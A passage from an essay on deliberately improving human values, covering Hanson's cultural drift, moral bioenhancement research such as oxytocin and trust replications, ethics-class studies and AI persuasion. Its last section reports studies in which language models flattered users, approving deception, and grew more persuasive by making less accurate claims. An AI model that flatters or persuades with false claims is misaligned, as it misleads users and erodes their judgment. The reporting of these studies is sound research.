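3. Today, elites around the world share much the same culture, wealth and peace protect it from the results of its mistakes, and both its values and its surroundings change fast.
4. Harmful changes to shared values can therefore accumulate. Hanson calls this cultural drift.
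5. He expects today's dominant civilisation to decline over a few centuries and give way to small, insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews.

He blames much of the change in values on activism, especially by the young. Mass attendance at high school and college brought young people together, and those who wanted to lead had a better chance if they started a new movement than if they joined an old one.

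Without a variety of cultures, a mistaken change in values would affect everyone and be harder to recognize. Suppose each of ten changes in values has a 10% chance of doing serious harm that takes a century to appear. If ten cultures each adopt a different one, about one culture will probably suffer, and the others can learn from it. If a single world culture adopts all ten, the chance of at least one serious mistake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and no society without that change will be left for comparison.

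Hanson offers limited evidence for his theory. He looked at 25 of the biggest activist movements of the past two centuries and judged that 17 had mainly appealed to changed values. Five had mainly appealed to new knowledge about the world, two to changes in the world and one to new knowledge about values. Only one of the 25, the campaign to deregulate drugs, asked for experiments to see what would work. He also estimates that the older generation eventually wins only about 2% of cultural conflicts with the young.

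In *Staying Like Foragers* (2026), Hanson adds that rich, safe societies are returning to the attitudes of ancient foragers, who settled moral questions by talking until the group agreed. He asked three AI language models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods and classify whether each change moved towards forager ways. Of the changes they could classify, 89% did so in the past century, compared with between 59% and 65% in each of the two centuries before that and 37% between 1400 and 1726.

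These figures depend heavily on who does the classifying. Hanson attributes the campaign against smoking mostly to changed values, but people in 1850 might well have supported it if they had known that smoking causes lung cancer. The 2% figure may partly reflect which conflicts people remember, since failed youth movements are easily forgotten. A reader of *We Need Elites To Value Adaption* objected to Hanson's habit of citing language models, which tend to flatter the user and make things up. Even if the forager figures are right, they don't show that the movement in values does harm, only which way values have moved.

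Other critics doubt the forecast. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the reply that a lot can happen in 50 to 100 years. Birth rates may recover, and the Amish may rediscover liberal values as they grow in number. Hanson also expects innovation to slow as population falls. One participant in the discussion found this implausible, and another answered that the best models and data support it. No one has observed a falling world population for long enough to be sure about any of this.

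The deeper problem, as with Hayek's inherited rules, is that values can help a culture survive without being good. Hanson would distrust new values that fail an "ancestor test", which asks whether people a century or two earlier could have been persuaded to adopt the change as a way of getting what they already wanted. In 1800, abolition might well have failed this test if the ancestors were planters from 1650, who wanted to get rich from sugar. The test again judges new values by old ones, and it would have protected some of the worst old values.

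Hanson doesn't escape the circularity problem. He wants to save this civilisation because he loves parts of it, especially open inquiry. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying he feels betrayed by a culture whose songs and festivals bring him to tears. His remedy also requires a deliberate change of values. He once hoped that futarchy, tied to a goal such as settling space, could produce policies that help a culture survive without anybody valuing survival for its own sake. He now thinks elites would denounce any result that offended their morals, so they would first have to come to value adaptiveness. Still, his warning about variety doesn't depend on his forecast. Anyone who plans to improve the whole world's values at once should worry about having nothing to compare the results with.

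### What a defensible programme would need

These objections suggest four conditions for any deliberate attempt to improve values: consent, reversibility, plural aims and no single controller.

Consent answers much of Lewis's complaint, at least for adults who understand the change and are free to refuse it. It also partly solves the circularity problem. Someone who wishes they cared more about distant strangers, and is still glad once they do, approves of the change by both their old and their new values. Neither Tom nor Ana could say that about the courses described earlier. But people who are proud of their cruelty won't volunteer to change, and young children have no settled values to consult, though, as Carlsmith says, parents can't avoid shaping them to some extent.

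Reversibility guards against mistakes, including value lock-in. A legal right to undo the changes isn't enough, because people whose values have changed may no longer want to. A safer programme would start with a small group, leave others as they are and compare the two groups after some years. This would give Hanson the comparison he wants, though it could miss harms that take a century to appear.

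A programme to improve values needs plural aims because people disagree about which values are better. In his doctoral thesis, Schaefer (2014) concluded that disagreement about moral norms, and about acceptable ways to influence people, seriously threatens many proposals for moral enhancement. A programme could concentrate on things that people with rival views all have reason to want, such as better information and an understanding of other people's lives, and let communities differ about the rest. This would preserve some of the variety that Hanson thinks is disappearing, but it wouldn't bring back the competition that used to remove harmful values unless communities were willing to learn from each other's failures.

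The case against a single controller applies even if the controller means well. In another essay, Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines that share a track through a city and then split towards distant towns. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but they would build very different worlds if either had unlimited power. Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the convenient assumption that human values would converge after enough reflection. If they wouldn't, handing the future to any one person or group would be dangerous for almost everyone else, however kind that group seemed today. Dividing control reduces this danger, but it doesn't give a vote to future generations, who would have to rely on being able to reverse what they inherit.

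The four conditions are not neutral, because they favour people who think they could be wrong. A fanatic will reject the conditions for that reason. For example, someone who believes unbelievers will burn in hell may see no reason to wait for their consent.

They also apply only to changing people's minds. If abolitionists had needed slaveholders to consent to better values, slavery might have lasted much longer. The British Parliament paid the owners £20 million in compensation when it abolished slavery in most of the empire, but it didn't require them to agree that slavery was wrong.

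## Does any method of improving values work?

A programme could respect consent, keep its changes reversible and still fail because its methods don't change anybody. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu doubt that moral education is enough. They point out that people have had it since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, and that morality has improved far less than technology has. Their remedy includes moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs, brain stimulation or genetic change to improve values. They argue for it in four steps.

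1. If you ought to do something, and a safe and affordable aid would make you more likely to do it, you ought to use the aid. If there is no such aid, you may have a duty to help develop one.
2. People often fail to do what they think is right because their altruism and their sense of justice are too weak.
3. Both traits have a biological basis, so biomedical means could in principle strengthen them.
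4. People therefore have a duty to look for such means, and to use them if they turn out to be safe and effective.

The third step is the weakest. Persson and Savulescu support it with findings that women are on average more altruistic than men, but upbringing could explain some of that difference. Even a trait with a clear biological basis, such as height, may be hard to change in an adult. They call their proposal cautious and ask only for research, alongside education and legal reform.

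They also define moral enhancement narrowly. In their view, a townsperson who takes the solvent to the depot for fear of a fine has not become a better person, because the motive is selfish. But the villagers downstream would be just as well off as if the motive were unselfish.

### Can a nasal spray make people kinder?

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding, was the most promising candidate. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave men either an oxytocin nasal spray or a placebo before a trust game, in which an investor decides how much money to send to a stranger. The experimenters triple the money, and the stranger decides how much to return. Investors who had taken oxytocin sent about 17% more on average.

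Leng, Leng and Ludwig (2022), in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, report that this became the most cited paper on the hormone. They mapped 1,892 papers on oxytocin and social behaviour, examined the ones other researchers relied on most, and concluded the evidence was weak. In one well-known experiment, 30 people guessed emotions from photographs of faces and got about 27 out of 36 right after oxytocin, compared with about 26 after a placebo. A later study with 80 people found no overall difference, and another found that oxytocin made people worse at the test.

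The findings on trust have had similar problems. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports two repetitions of an experiment in which people put private information in an envelope and could leave it open or seal it. The original study found that oxytocin had a very large effect. Neither repetition found an effect, although they could have missed a small one.

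The most thorough test came from a team that included the 2005 paper's senior author. For *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust*, Fehr, Declerck and colleagues (2020) published their plan in advance and recruited enough people to have a better than 95% chance of detecting the effect they were looking for. Oxytocin made no difference to trust when the players had minimal contact with each other. When they had no contact, there was a hint that it might increase trust among generally distrustful people, but the researchers had not planned that analysis.

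Several of the same researchers then tested the hint properly. In *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues recruited 359 distrustful men for a completely anonymous game and found that oxytocin increased trust by roughly 15%. For example, a man who would have sent $4.00 would send about $4.60. This is much better evidence than the original study because the researchers predicted the result in advance. But it applies only to distrustful men playing with anonymous strangers.

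Trust is also different from kindness. Someone who trusts more people will cooperate with more of them, but will also lose more money to swindlers. Oxytocin may also make people more trusting only toward certain others. *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder* cites a meta-analysis in which oxytocin raised people's trust in members of their own group but not in outsiders. Persson and Savulescu themselves mention experiments in which people who had taken oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice someone of another race than someone of their own race to save a group.

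If those results are right, oxytocin might make the townspeople fonder of each other without helping the village. But the results come from the same field as the failed replications, so they deserve as much suspicion as the positive findings about trust.

### What other drugs and brain stimulation do

Some common medicines also affect moral judgment. *Normal Human Variation* describes a study of citalopram, an antidepressant that raises levels of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Participants who took it were less willing to endorse killing one person to save several, for instance by pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters* reports a similar effect from propranolol, a blood pressure drug that also seems to reduce unconscious racial bias. Drugs like citalopram may also make people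 fairer and more cooperative.

So both drugs made people give less weight to the number of lives saved. This is awkward for Persson and Savulescu, who want people to stop thinking that doing harm is worse than allowing it. A stronger aversion to doing harm might be good in a violent criminal, but it could lead a health minister to reject a vaccine that would save thousands of children. The experiments don't show that it would, because pushing a man to his death is very different from approving a vaccine.

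Researchers have also changed moral judgments with magnetic pulses to the head. In 2010, Liane Young and colleagues used them to disrupt a brain region that helps people think about what others believe. Participants were then slightly less harsh than usual in judging someone who had tried to poison a friend but had used sugar by mistake. In a sense they gave more weight to the outcome, since nobody had died, but few people would call that an improvement.

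Darby and Pascual-Leone (2017), in *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, argue that there is probably no single moral capacity to improve, because moral behaviour depends on several interacting brain networks. They conclude that brain stimulation can alter moral behaviour but is unlikely to improve it in every situation, and may sometimes make it worse.

No drug or device has yet reliably made people more just or altruistic for months or years. There is far more philosophical writing about moral bioenhancement than experimental evidence on it. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) found 85 articles giving ethical reasons for or against it. Psychedelic drugs are a newer candidate, but *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (Streicher, Register and colleagues, 2025) is only a plan for reviewing the ethical arguments.

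### Could stronger motives make things worse?

In *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, Sparrow (2014) gives two examples of good feelings leading to bad decisions. A judge might acquit a guilty defendant out of empathy, and a parent might neglect a child because of excessive concern for justice towards strangers. If moral judgment depends on a balance between feelings, strengthening one could upset the balance.

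Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, has the same worry about weakening bad feelings. The philosopher Tom Douglas had suggested reducing emotions such as racial aversion and violent aggression. Harris doubts that any drug could remove an aversion to other races and leave an aversion to torturers intact. He also thinks racism rests largely on false beliefs, which education can correct.

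Persson and Savulescu reply that drugs would have to work with moral reasoning. They accept that education can reduce racism, but say that people who know what is right often don't do it. Psychopaths are an extreme case, because therapy and argument don't seem to give them more concern for others.

That is a good reason not to rely on reasoning alone, but Persson and Savulescu's own definition has a problem. They count a change as moral enhancement if it makes people more likely to do what they *think* they ought to do, and some people are wrong about what they ought to do. Andersson, in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed*, points out in a reply to a reader that a racist may already be acting on his moral judgments. Stronger motivation would make him worse. Tom and Ana would each campaign harder, and a fanatic would be more dangerous. Persson and Savulescu would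 also correct such people's beliefs, but their programme would then depend on persuading people who have already resisted the arguments.

Carter and Gordon go further in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, arguing that improving someone's thinking and improving their morality can't be wholly separate projects. They say that thinking well includes wisdom, and that part of wisdom is knowing how to live. This is plausible about wisdom, but a drug that only improved memory could still help a terrorist design a virus.

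### Would people still be free?

Harris's best-known objection is that doing right is a choice only if people are also able to do wrong. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall".

Persson and Savulescu answer with a dilemma. If people can be free even though causes fully determine what they do, someone with stronger moral motives is as free as a naturally kind person. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their decisions, no drug could fully determine them either. The second half is incomplete, because a drug might work by removing that kind of freedom. The first half is convincing, because few people think a woman who would never hurt a child is less free than a man who has to struggle not to.

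The dispute is harder when something blocks the choice itself. Savulescu and Persson imagined a "God Machine", a computer that reads everyone's thoughts and changes the mind of anyone about to commit murder, torture or rape. Harris compares living under it to slavery. Persson and Savulescu (2016) reply in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* that the machine would leave people free to do anything else, including commit petty theft. They also argue that a person who decides against murder for good reasons deserves credit for it, even if the machine would otherwise have stepped in. In the same way, a man who happily stays in a room stays freely, even if somebody has locked the door without telling him.

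The machine is a thought experiment, and they don't expect anyone to build it soon, if ever. They add that an elected assembly could review its rules, except for a few permanent ones, such as the ban on killing innocent people. If the members were about to vote to change a permanent rule, the machine would stop them, which would be value lock-in. Even a ban on murder could be risky to lock in, because people would have to be right the first time about who counts as innocent, and perhaps about whether a fetus does. The machine also wouldn't help the village, because pouring away a tin of solvent isn't murder.

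### Who would take the treatment?

Suppose a safe pill made people care about strangers. A townsperson who took it would start spending an hour on trips to the depot to benefit the village downstream. People who already cared about the village might take the pill, but the others would have no reason to. Sparrow makes this argument about climate change, saying that a voluntary programme would need people to already have the solidarity it is meant to create. Terrorists would be even less likely to volunteer. He concludes that the programme would have to be compulsory, perhaps with drugs in the drinking water.

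Persson and Savulescu don't rule out compulsion. They think that treatment might work best on children and that parents and laws already coerce people for good reasons. But a law against theft leaves a thief free to argue for its repeal, whereas a treatment that changed his values might remove his wish to do so.

Sparrow worries mainly about equality. Treatments rarely work equally well on everyone, so some people would become measurably more moral than others. Voters who want good decisions would then have a reason to let the most moral people make them. Sparrow doesn't claim that this would be wrong if it worked, but he thinks the greater danger is that it would seem to work when it didn't. A claim that somebody was morally superior would be hard to disprove, and rulers have long liked making such claims about themselves. He also thinks that even debating the idea encourages people to believe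 that some are born good and others bad.

The danger of false claims seems real, but the argument that enhanced people should rule is weaker. Equal votes also let people protect themselves from rulers who misunderstand their lives, and being kind doesn't make a ruler less likely to misunderstand them.

Another problem is that flawed people would have to develop the treatment, choose its aims and decide who gets it. Persson and Savulescu call this the bootstrapping problem. Andersson thinks it defeats the plan, because people who are too flawed to cooperate on climate change are also too flawed to run a worldwide programme of moral improvement, and people who aren't that flawed don't need one. Russell ran into the same difficulty with his benevolent physiologists.

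One of Andersson's readers replied that the objection would also count against moral education, since flawed parents and teachers run it. People may judge well most of the time and fail badly on occasion, and if so, they could use their good judgment to guard against those failures. Another reader suggested that a treatment might spread without anyone planning it. Hospitals, schools and banks might prefer to hire people who had taken it, so ambitious people would take it to get jobs. But a third pointed out that employers often want loyalty, which isn't the same as concern for everybody.

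These replies show that bootstrapping is possible, but not that it would be fast enough. Persson and Savulescu accept that discovering the treatments may take decades, and "quite possibly too much time".

In *Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress?*, Fabiano (2020) argues that societies should try both biomedical and traditional methods. Buchanan and Powell cite the abolition of slavery as proof that traditional methods work. Fabiano replies that abolition was slow and took a civil war in the United States, and that the war might have been avoided if abolitionists had had a treatment that made slaveholders see the people they owned as equals. But slaveholders would have been unlikely to volunteer for it, and anyone able to force it on them could probably have freed the slaves by force.

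### What happened when students discussed eating meat

Schools already use argument to change people's moral views, but researchers have rarely checked whether behaviour changes too. In surveys by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, ethics professors were more likely than other professors to disapprove of eating meat, but about as likely to have eaten it at their last dinner.

Students may be easier to influence. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) was the first controlled study of ordinary university teaching to measure what students did outside the classroom.

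1. They assigned about 1,300 students in four large philosophy classes to one of two topics, the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity.
2. Each student read a philosophy article on the topic, could watch a related video, and took part in a 50-minute discussion.
3. A questionnaire later asked all the students about both topics.
4. The researchers also obtained more than 13,000 receipts from campus restaurants, covering 495 of the students before and after the class.

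Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. The share of meal-sized purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

This is strong evidence by the standards of the subject, because it comes from receipts rather than students' accounts of their own behavior. But the receipts don't show what students ate elsewhere, and we can't tell from the study whether the article, the video or the discussion made the difference. A second study by the same team found a similar drop, from 51% to 42%, though the comparison group wasn't chosen at random and the team had receipts for only 113 of the students who took the class.

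The effect may last. In a separate trial at an American college, Andrew Jalil and colleagues gave students a 50-minute talk about meat, climate change and health. Over the next three years, these students chose meat about 6 percentage points less often than students who had heard a different talk. Some may have eaten less meat for the sake of their own health, so the trial is better evidence of a lasting change in habits than in values.

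None of this shows that the students became more moral in general. They changed their minds about one practice after hearing mainly one side of the argument. Someone who believes that animals don't matter would call this indoctrination, and the receipts can't show whether they would be right.

### Does advice from AI systems improve anyone?

AI systems can change people's opinions, and they can hold private discussions with millions of people at once. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. The models were most persuasive when their answers included many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. A month after talking to one model, participants retained roughly 40% of the original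 change in opinion.

Someone who changes their mind because of a false claim has not improved, even if the new opinion happens to be right. The same system can also push people in opposite directions. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed 767 people advice from ChatGPT either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. People's judgments tended to shift toward the advice they saw, though most said they would have reached the same judgment without it. At most one of the two shifts can have been an improvement, but both would count as successes in an experiment that measured only persuasion.

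Users may not want advice that improves them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models approved of users' behaviour about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with about 1,600 people, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. This supports the suspicion that Tom would choose the adviser who helps with his speech over the one who questions his argument.

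An AI adviser that didn't flatter might still judge outcomes poorly. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung and colleagues compared several models with a sample of Americans. The models had a stronger omission bias, or preference for inaction, than the people did. Most of them also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. Developers may be able to correct these faults, but the models tested would have given bad advice about a vaccine.

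To show that advice improves people, an experiment would need to measure more than whether they agree with the advice. It could test whether they know more facts afterwards, can state the best case against their new view, and still hold that view after hearing the case against it. Schaefer and Savulescu's standards for good moral reasoning could provide further tests.

### Can anything make people weigh outcomes more?

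The best evidence comes from short reasoning exercises. Baron's Golden Rule argument largely removed the omission bias about vaccines, and Bartels's students came to favour vaccination when they saw both decisions side by side. In 2019, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman asked people to imagine that they had an equal chance of being anyone affected by a decision. Across seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants, this made them more likely to favour the greater good, including when they chose which charity should receive a real donation.

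But these experiments measured judgments made within minutes of the exercise, so they don't show that people use the same reasoning when they vote. The exercises should also work better on someone who has never compared the outcomes than on Tom, who has compared them and thinks they are irrelevant.

### How much could change in ten years?

| Method | Effect | How long it lasts | Reach and speed |
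|---|---|---|---|
| **Oxytocin** | About 15% more trust among distrustful men, none in the main replication | Measured in one session | Few people would keep taking it |
| **Citalopram and propranolol** | Less willingness to harm one person to save several | Measured while the drug was active | Already in wide use, but not for this purpose |
| **Ethics class** | About 7 percentage points fewer meals with meat | Three years in a similar trial | Slow, since it mostly reaches the young |
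| **Conversation with an AI system** | Changes political opinions in either direction | About 40% left after a month | Millions of people within weeks |
| **Reasoning exercise** | More weight on outcomes | Measured within minutes | Cheap, but people have to take part |

Suppose a quarter of a country's adults take the class on meat over the next ten years, and its effects never fade. A 14-percentage-point difference in their opinions would move national opinion by 3.5 points, and the 7-point fall in their purchases would lower the national figure by less than 2 points. That could decide a close vote on farming but would hardly transform a society's values. A deliberative weekend like the one in Dallas has larger effects at first, but most fade within a year.

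Opinion on a single issue can move much faster than that. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 40% in 2009 to 60% in 2015. No pill or course produced that change, and the effects of campaigns, court rulings, television and friends who came out are hard to separate. This shows that ten years can be long enough for opinion to shift, but it doesn't provide a method that a government could use to increase concern for distant strangers or future generations.

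AI systems are the only method in the table with enough reach to change a whole society's opinions within a decade. They may not succeed, because their effects fade and rival systems could argue for opposite views. A company or government that controlled the systems most people consulted would face less opposition, but a defensible programme has to avoid control by a single party.
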